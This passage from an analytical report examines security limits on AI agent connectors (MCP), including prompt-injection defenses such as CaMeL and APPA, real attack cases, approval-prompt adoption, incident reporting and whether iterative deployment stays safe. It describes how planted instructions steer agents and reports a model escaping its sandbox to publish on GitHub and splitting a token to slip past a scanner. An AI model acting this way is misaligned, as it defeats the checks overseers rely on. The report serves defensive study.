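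If the host classifies every tool correctly, a stranger's text can't lead an unsupervised agent to misuse private data in the same session. But classification is difficult, for example with tools that read web pages. A stranger's text can also affect a later session if an agent saves it to a file that is then treated as trusted. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, such as carelessly copying passwords, which Li and colleagues measured.

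Tim Kellogg proposed a simpler version, which Willison described in *MCP Colors* (2025). Someone marks each tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and the agent avoids mixing the two. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) automates a similar rule for an imaginary company. When an agent can read the company's database, a filter removes its permission to email outsiders or make web requests.

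Meta doesn't say how many tasks would be lost under the rule, but admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit within it. The dentist example is one of them, because the assistant reads the clinic's replies, looks at a private calendar and sends email. The user would have to approve each message or limit the assistant to the clinic's address.

### Tracking where data came from

A more precise approach is to attach a label to the data instead of the whole session's tools. APPA, a system that can run at a gateway between a host and its connectors, records who may read a piece of data and how far to trust it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the narrower set of readers and the lower level of trust. With R for the readers and t for trust, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write this as

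(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose only the user and her accountant may read her tax return, and only she and the clinic may read the clinic's email, which counts as suspicious. After an agent has read both, only the user may receive what it writes, and all of it counts as suspicious. This stops the tax return from reaching the clinic, but it also stops the agent from sending the accountant an ordinary summary of the return, even if the email didn't affect the summary.

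Kravchenko and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the agent read suspicious material in a separate branch that can return only an answer in a fixed form. The branch might report "Thursday" or "Friday" but couldn't return a new instruction. A hostile email could still make it report the wrong day. In tests, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and none of the attacks in 1,320 protected runs succeeded. The guarantee assumes someone has correctly described what each tool reads and sends. APPA can start with unlabelled tools, but it blocks any action that needs a missing label if it has no approved way to work out that label.

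CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, splits the work between two models. One takes the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. The other reads emails and web pages but can't call tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each call against any rules about data before making it.

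If the patient asks CaMeL to move her appointment, the program might find the event, take the clinic's address from it and write to the clinic. An instruction hidden in the event can't add a step that forwards her inbox. It could still supply a false address for the clinic, so CaMeL also needs a rule about which addresses may receive her data.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, gives the most recent figures on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. It tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result. The loss was smaller in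 an earlier test with a single agent, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from older models. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Users of the strongest models would therefore complete noticeably fewer tasks with CaMeL, for a small measured benefit. CaMeL would help them more against attackers who adapt to their model, since fixed benchmark attacks don't measure how well a model resists adaptive ones.

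Limits on tools interfere more with legitimate work when the text an agent reads has to determine what it does, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a document. *Trident* (2026) tested such tasks with its own three-model design. On tasks where the text decided part of the plan, its agents completed 56.7% to 74.2% of runs even without an attack. On the same benchmark, CaMeL's data rules often blocked harmless calls because those calls depended on untrusted text.

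*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES, another tracking system. The loss seems to depend heavily on how much of the plan the agent must work out as it goes.

### Fixed versions and company gateways

A host can store a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves the tool, and refuse to call the tool if the definition changes. For a local connector, the host can also lock the code version. Together, these measures guarantee that the user keeps the connector she approved, as long as the code doesn't load anything new when it runs. For a remote connector, the host can lock only the definition.

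Locking a version doesn't normally prevent the agent from finishing tasks. It may even help, since models did worse after connector updates in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The main drawback is that repairs arrive later.

A company gateway is a program that every tool call has to pass through. It can refuse any connector that isn't on an approved list. This guarantees that unlisted connectors get no calls, as long as employees can't bypass the gateway, for example by running a connector on their own laptops. A list of connectors is also a coarse control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions a company has authorized, so the gateway also needs rules about actions and data.

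There seems to be no published measurement of how many tasks agents can no longer complete when a company limits them to an approved list of tools. The number would depend mostly on which tools the company leaves out. The failures would probably be like that of the agent that couldn't order an iPad because its ServiceNow connector had no tool for placing orders.

### Two real cases under each limit

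The table applies these limits to the Git and Filesystem pair and to the calendar entry that ran code. Its results are inferences from how each limit works, because nobody has rerun the two attacks against all the limits.

| Limit | Git and Filesystem pair | Calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stopped if the Git connector can't create repositories | Stopped if the agent has no tool for running commands |
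| Sandbox | Commands run but can't reach outside the box | Commands run but can't reach outside the box |
| Accurate MCP labels | Host could ask before each change | Host could ask before the command |
| Rule of Two | Supervision required | Supervision required |
| CaMeL | Stopped for ordinary requests | Stopped, probably along with the task |
| Fixed version | No effect | No effect |
| Approved list | Stopped only if one connector is missing from the list | Stopped only if one connector is missing from the list |

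Least privilege would have been the easiest way to stop the Git attack. Anthropic's repair removed the tool for creating repositories, which few users would have missed. But someone first had to know that the tool was dangerous, and Anthropic learned this from a test of the two connectors together. A list of approved connectors would probably not have stopped the attack, because both connectors came from Anthropic and a company had little reason to reject either.

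Supervision would have depended on the user's knowledge. In the Git case, she would have seen a request to write a settings file and needed to know that Git runs commands listed there. The calendar request would have been easier to judge because it named a program to download and run. But according to Anthropic, that attack works only if the user has switched off the prompts that show such requests.

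CaMeL would have written its program before reading the calendar. Asked to check the latest events and "take care of it", it might have written a program that looks for clashes, with no reason to include a step that runs commands. It also would not have run a real maintenance job that a programmer keeps in her calendar, because her instruction reaches the model in the same way as the attacker's.

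These limits can replace many tests of combinations, but they need testing too. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's software can miss some indirect ways untrusted data affects a value. A host's maker could look for such gaps in one piece of software, which is far more practical than testing trillions of sets of connectors.

### A formal framework and its missing proof

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, try to state precisely what a safe system of connectors would guarantee. They define four properties:

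- **Tool integrity:** at every call, the tool's definition is the one the user approved.
- **Data confinement:** data doesn't pass to a less secure area unless someone has authorized it.
- **Privilege boundedness:** the agent's permissions stay within those it was granted and those its active tools declare.
- **Context isolation:** what the agent learns from one connector doesn't enter a call to another without authorization.

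Only some of the properties keep the tax return from reaching a stranger. Privilege boundedness doesn't prevent the leak, because the user allowed both reading and sending, and the tools declare both. Data confinement prevents it if someone has marked the return as private. Context isolation also prevents it, but it stops the assistant from copying the clinic's address out of the calendar unless a policy makes an exception, and writing these exceptions is much of the difficulty.

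Acharya and Gupta prove that a host can check tool integrity by comparing fingerprints before each call. They acknowledge that a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the tool still behaves as it did. To control combinations, they propose a table that lists, for each ordered pair of tools, whether the agent may use the second after the first.

A table of tool pairs would have about 31 billion entries for the 177,436 tools that Stein counted, so people would have to write rules for kinds of tools instead. Such a table also can't express Willison's test, because it can block the combination of three abilities only by forbidding two of them together, even though that pair is tolerable without the third.

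Acharya and Gupta report that no existing defence covers more than 34% of 23 kinds of attack, whereas their design, MCPShield, covers 91%. Both figures are easy to misread. The 34% is for a benchmark, which can't be used as a defence. The 91% means that the design includes some answer to 21 of the 23 kinds of attack, but nobody has built it yet.

They leave open whether guarantees about individual components still hold when people combine them, which is the proof that would matter most for combinations. They argue that methods from cryptography don't carry over directly because tools communicate in ordinary language and models don't always respond the same way.

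Peters-Gill and colleagues have since shown that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold in general. In their demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL. The first fetched data about job applicants from a database, the second summarised it, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed into the summary, which the third agent received as part of its user's request. That agent then emailed the data to an outsider as well. The researchers prove that the same thing can happen in any hierarchy of two or more reasonably flexible agents if one tool returns untrusted data.

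They also offer a fix, in which agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels. With it, none of the benchmark attacks succeeded, but the share of maintenance tasks that agents completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The fix works because the same software enforces the separation at every boundary. A stranger's remote connector may use its own model, and the host can't make that model keep instructions and data separate.

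### How many people use these limits

All of these limits are optional, and nobody can require them across an open ecosystem. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 popular open-source host applications and developer kits. By default, 32 of them had no approval step before a tool call, including 16 of the 25 applications. The "destructive" label made no difference in 39 of the 41.

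Connectors rarely make up for this, since an estimated 90% of destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step of their own. The developer of a connector for the mapping program QGIS left confirmation off by default, reasoning that hosts already ask users to confirm. When the researchers paired destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. Adding seven closed products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered the share to 47.5%.

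Use of the other limits is harder to count. According to Model Context Protocol, about 17% of users of GitHub's connector turn on its read-only mode. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,200 connector entries from the settings files of public projects, but leaves counting how many specify a fixed version to later research. CaMeL and similar systems have benchmark results but no comparable figures for everyday use.

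Low adoption also exposes the people who write to a user, because limits on their own computers don't cover the messages in her inbox.

However, the few dozen companies and projects that make the applications could provide most of this protection without waiting for the developers of more than 20,000 connectors. Yao and colleagues calculate that if the 25 applications asked for approval before using any tool not labelled as read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools labelled as safe, and their true share is probably larger because the search missed many tools.

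The drawback would be many more prompts. Among tools that the researchers had flagged but then judged not to be destructive, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People already approve most of the dangerous commands they see, so many of the new prompts probably wouldn't protect anyone. A sandbox that is on by default doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it would break connectors such as Desktop Commander, which people install because it can access the whole computer.

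## Whether open connectors undermine learning from gradual deployment

Few host applications limit tools by default, and nobody can test most sets of connectors in advance, so people will discover many faults by using the connectors. Some AI companies regard learning from use as a safety method. OpenAI calls it iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using what it learns from the failures of each step to guide the next.

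### The case for small steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated early systems more cautiously than their abilities seemed to require, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and wants to "learn from the current system" to make the next one safe. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, its failures should be only a little worse than those people have already dealt with, so engineers can study them and society has time to adapt.

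OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expects that it may release some future models only to trusted users.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. In one exercise, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post the results only to Slack. But the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then published its work on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

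OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

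This is how iterative deployment should work. OpenAI says it worked because use was "limited and monitored". OpenAI chose who could use the model, had records of what the model did and could switch it off. But even though OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries. That did no harm here, but a leaked customer list would be just as hard to take back.

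### The argument against relying on it here

Open connectors may break the link between small steps in capability and small failures. The argument is:

1. The harm a system can do depends on its affordances as well as its capabilities.
2. Open connectors add affordances without a decision by the model developer.
3. Most combinations get their first trial in real use.
4. A model upgrade reaches every installed connector at once, so a small step in capability can meet a large stock of access.
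5. Gradual model releases therefore don't ensure gradual growth in risk.

For example, suppose a developer releases two models a year apart, and the newer one is slightly better at long tasks. In between, a million people install connectors that can pay bills. The increase in capability is small, but the newer model launches with far more access than the older one did.

The argument doesn't predict a disaster. It only denies that small steps between models are enough to keep failures small.

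### Who gives a model its access

OpenAI treats access as part of the danger when it rates a model's risk. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI means that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

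Connectors give ordinary models access that otherwise only an unusually persistent model would get. The model that escaped its sandbox had to search for an hour, and earlier models gave up. With a GitHub connector, any of them could have published the results in a single call. A strong enough model may still get access for itself, as that one did, and then it matters less what people have installed.

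Model developers are also more involved than the argument suggests. They chose to support MCP, they run directories, and they can monitor some of the activity. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. The review doesn't depend on who wrote the tool, so it could catch a misused connector that OpenAI has never examined. But OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems. Developers also can't monitor a downloaded model running on somebody else's computer.

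Developers chose to allow strangers' connectors, and they could reverse or narrow that decision. The argument still holds because they don't decide on each new connector, so access grows before their next safety assessment.

### Small additions with a shared cause

Most connectors add very little. Nearly every public tool has a substitute, most tools that take actions support medium-stakes work, and one person's calendar connector doesn't affect her neighbour. A supporter of iterative deployment could say that each installation is a small step, and that any damage would stay within one household or company.

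This is a good answer for accidents that happen independently of each other, but a weaker one when many failures have the same cause. If 100,000 people use one model with their email, a fault in that model can affect all of them in the same week, even though each installed only one small program. A bad update to a popular connector can do the same, as `postmark-mcp` did on a small scale. Because installs are concentrated in a few connectors, the problem is easier to study, but one fault also reaches more people.

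### First trials in real use

Supporters of iterative deployment may accept that most combinations are first tried in real use, because that is where they expect to learn. They can add that outsiders find faults that no laboratory would have had time to look for, and several cases support this. LayerX found the calendar attack, Cyata found what Anthropic's Git and Filesystem connectors could do together, and Mohiuddin found the same flaw in connectors from five unrelated organisations. The official record of the Git flaw listed no known exploitation when Anthropic's fixes came out.

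But outsiders mostly look for flaws that an attacker could use. A security company can sell protection against those, and an independent researcher gets credit for reporting them. They gain much less from discovering that a model carelessly copies passwords from web pages into reports. Faults can also remain after outsiders find them. Anthropic took nearly six months to repair the Git connector completely, and declined to change anything in response to the calendar attack.

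The claim that known failures have been limited and led to fixes is therefore only partly true, and it covers only failures that somebody noticed. The people who first tried OpenAI's long-running model worked under observation, at a company that could learn from the result. Someone who connects her bank account to a chat app is also running a first trial, but possibly with nobody watching.

### A new model with old connectors

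A model upgrade doesn't necessarily reach every connector at once, because many users can choose between models, companies may stay with an older version, and a developer can release the new model to a small group first. Still, a new model can start using a tool without any action from the connector's author, and hosts don't generally ask users to approve their connectors again.

Upgrading a model can also reduce one danger even when it increases another. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, planted instructions that often worked on one model never worked on two others with the same tools. A developer that makes its model better at ignoring such instructions makes thousands of existing connectors safer at once, including ones it doesn't know about.

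The most serious objection is that weaker models had the same access and would have failed with it first. Whether those failures would have served as a warning depends on how many steps the harm takes. Suppose a model starts a harmful sequence of calls in 100,000 sessions and completes each step with probability q, independently of the others. The expected number of completed sequences with k steps is 100,000 × q^k.

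| Success rate per step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9,000 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 98 |
| 70% | 49,000 | 2,825 |

The objection is right for two-step harms such as the calendar attack. Even the weakest model here causes thousands of failures, so people would know about the problem long before a better model arrived.

For ten-step harms, whether gradual deployment gives a useful warning depends on the size of the jump between models. If developers release a 50% model between the 30% one and the 70% one, the 98 failures are a useful warning. If they skip it, the first clear sign is nearly 3,000 failures. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model may recover from a mistake.

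The calculation also assumes that weaker models try to escape. OpenAI reports that its previous models, when they met the limits of a sandbox, "would simply stop and return to the user", so they produced no failed escape attempts to learn from. The new model was more persistent, and OpenAI's existing tests missed the resulting behavior. This is one company's experience with one model, but it is direct evidence that a weaker model's good record may not carry over to a stronger one.

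Ninety-eight failures also give no warning unless people hear about them. If people notice, report and correctly explain one failure in fifty, 98 failures produce about two such reports.

### Who collects reports of failures

Aviation is the usual model for learning from accidents. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that official statistics comparing accidents with miles flown have made people trust flying far more. Connectors have no reliable accident count and no equivalent of miles flown, for which downloads are a poor substitute.

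Laws on reporting AI incidents mainly cover severe cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reporting deadlines run from two days for infrastructure to 15 days for most other cases. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers catastrophic harm and deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control. It also covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

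Leaking a tax return to a stranger is far below California's reporting threshold. It might count as a breach of fundamental rights in the EU, but the AI Act's reporting duty applies to makers of high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant usually isn't high-risk.

Public databases accept smaller cases, but they depend heavily on press reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and of hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. OECD's *Security Risks of Autonomous AI Agents Using MCP in Enterprises* (2026) is listed as a hazard, with the note "No actual incident reported". The monitor classifies the calendar attack as an incident in OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, although LayerX had demonstrated the attack and had not found any victims. Under the OECD's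 definitions, it looks more like a hazard.

An AI system wrote the text of both entries. The entry on the calendar attack names Google Calendar but describes the second connector only as "extensions with system-level access", so someone searching the monitor for dangerous combinations wouldn't learn from it which connector LayerX meant.

Near misses, such as a weak model completing eight of ten harmful steps, would be more useful than either kind of entry because they show a danger before anyone gets hurt. The incident reporting framework in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes events that "did or could have caused harm". But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely track theirs.

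#### What developers know and publish

Companies have more information than the databases do. AI Incident Database staff point out that many firms collect user complaints and bug reports, which partly serve as incident reports but don't use the word "harm". They suggest that the risk of being sued over a product may make companies more reluctant to collect incidents labeled as "harm".

A developer can also notice failures that its users miss. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI reviewers that examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour, and some of the problems seemed imperceptible to people. But because the search starts from a user's displeasure, it would miss a password buried in a report that the user was happy with. Automatic monitoring doesn't replace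 human reports either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Developers may also not disclose what they see. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is an improvement, but it is voluntary. It covers misalignment at OpenAI, so it isn't designed for a leak between two strangers'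 connectors on a customer's computer.

#### Tracing a failure to a combination

The cause of an incident may be unclear even if it is reported promptly. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public information is not enough to explain what an agent did. Investigators need logs of its activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. They also need to separate the causes when an incident has several. If an instruction planted in a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the page, the agent's design and the agent's misreading of its task may all have contributed.

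With open connectors, this evidence is spread among people who don't know each other. The developer may have the model's reasoning, the host application has the list of tools, and only the operator of a remote connector can say what its code did at the time. The user may have only the result. For others to learn from a report about a combination, it would need to include at least the model, the host application, every connector with its version, and the order of the calls. Most hosts in Majeed and colleagues' sample keep logs, so some of this information exists. But a full log can contain private information, such as letters from the user's doctor, which is a good reason not to send it to a database.

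When several changes cause a problem together, the cause is hard to find even inside one company. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users too much. OpenAI had made all the changes itself and had all the records, but it was still unsure of the cause. Ezell and colleagues quote its explanation that several changes, which "had looked beneficial individually", may have caused the problem together.

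### What each side would have to show

Supporters of gradual deployment need evidence that connector failures appear while they are still small, that someone able to act hears about them, and that a fix reaches other users before a stronger model makes the fault worse. The Git connector case provides most of this evidence. The calendar attack is publicly known, but the combination that allowed it is still possible, so it provides only part of the evidence.

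Critics would have to show that a new model, working with connectors people already had, did much more harm than its predecessors' record suggested, because growing access alone doesn't prove their point. There seems to be no such published case. The sandbox escape is the nearest example of a sudden change in behaviour, but it happened inside OpenAI and did little damage.

Developers could produce the missing evidence. OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. A developer could similarly compare the old and new models on its users' most common sets of tools before an upgrade. It could also release a new model first to sessions without payment tools or whole-computer access. Both access and capability would then grow in steps, which is closer to what the case for iterative deployment assumes.

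The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that the company's post on safety subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The question hardly arises with connectors, because nobody has to make or defend a decision to release a particular combination of model and connectors.

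OpenAI has since taken on more of the burden for its own models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI does not want to rely only on lessons from use. But developers writing such a document during training can only guess which tools strangers will later offer the model.

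### Harms that allow a second attempt

Society can learn from a failure only if someone is left to learn from it and has time to act. This is possible even when the harm to the victim is permanent. If an agent sends a user's cryptocurrency to the wrong address, she may never get it back, but the maker of the host application can prevent the next loss. The argument about gradual deployment is most serious for harms so large that society would not get a second chance.

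Stix and colleagues sort events by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" covers limited harm that people can easily contain, including the deleted database and the unrequested purchase. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control causes permanent harm to everyone, such as human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios in the literature that they could classify this way, eight were bounded and four were strict. None matched the scale of anything that had happened by late 2025.

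Only a strict catastrophe completely rules out a second attempt. But few people would accept a bounded catastrophe in order to learn from it, so learning from gradual deployment depends on deviations giving enough warning of both kinds. Stix and colleagues think some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", but they list identifying which ones as an open research question.

Only indirect evidence links connectors to anything more serious than a deviation. Models now have some of the skill needed to cause such an event, since OpenAI believes that Astra can break into well-protected systems. Payment connectors have multiplied, and 14% of the tools in Stein's collection support finance and business management. AI is also entering places where failures would be severe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky find in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that it is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in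 the United States faster than operators can guard against the risks.

None of this shows that a stranger's connector has given a model control over a power grid, or is about to. Public connectors are mostly programmers' tools. Those that reach industrial or financial systems are more likely to be private, so their absence from public records is weak evidence that they are safe. Stix and colleagues also reported in 2025 that experts considered models not yet capable enough to cause loss of control. Astra's rating came about ten months later, but it measures only hacking skill, one of several abilities researchers think might be needed for that.

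### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues state the worry most clearly. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced AI system has enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control, or could obtain them without help. Harm begins only with a catalyst, which can be misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers didn't intend) or an ordinary malfunction.

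Society could reach this state because a system takes access that nobody meant to give it, or because people accept a little more risk each time for a more useful product. Open connectors fit the second path well. No single installation creates the state, and nobody can notice when all the installations together have created it. The report's advice to give a system only the access it needs works for a ministry or a bank, where somebody decides what to allow, but it is much harder to apply when millions of people each decide for themselves.

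Stix and colleagues argue that once society is in this state, "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless somebody can guarantee that no catalyst will occur. They add that the risk must be reassessed whenever a system's capabilities, affordances or permissions change. Every installation of an open connector makes such a change.

The dice comparison proves less than it seems to. If each deployment carries a 0.1% chance of loss of control, the chance over 1,000 deployments is

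1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

But this assumes that the chance never falls. If the first deployment carries a 1% chance and people learn enough to halve it each time, the total stays below 2% however many deployments follow. Deployment can therefore stay safe over the long run if the risk shrinks fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. The disagreement is about whether learning reduces the danger faster than models' new skills and access increase it. Iterative deployment is meant to produce that learning, but uncoordinated access makes both the danger and the learning harder to measure.

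Stix and colleagues don't think disaster is inevitable. They want society to avoid entering this state or, if it can't, to hold off the danger with testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans.

### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They regard making models behave well as one defence among several, and call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that works whatever model someone uses.

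*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes fields, largely for safety reasons. If that holds, a hospital won't let an agent prescribe drugs merely because somebody has published a connector for it. Risky access would grow only as fast as hospital committees approved it, which would leave time to learn from gradual deployment.

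Pendleton and colleagues' account of critical infrastructure suggests the opposite. Connectors also avoid some of the usual delays, because an employee can install one without a committee's approval. A hospital may take two years to approve an agent, while a doctor there can link her own chat app to her work email in two minutes. Institutions slow risky access only where they control what people can connect, for example through a company gateway that employees can't bypass.

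The emphasis on resilience is still the more useful part of this view for connectors, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the dangerous combination. Backups allow a deleted folder to be restored, and short expiry times limit how long a stolen access token works. Such measures make otherwise permanent harms recoverable, so that learning from failure can work. They do little for a leaked secret, which nobody can make secret again.

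Somebody has to pay for these measures, and the users who most need backups often don't have them. Here too, makers of host applications could do more than the many connector authors. A host could save a copy of any file before a tool changes it, or hold every large payment for a day. It could do this whichever connector the user installed, even if no earlier model had damaged a file or made a wrong payment.
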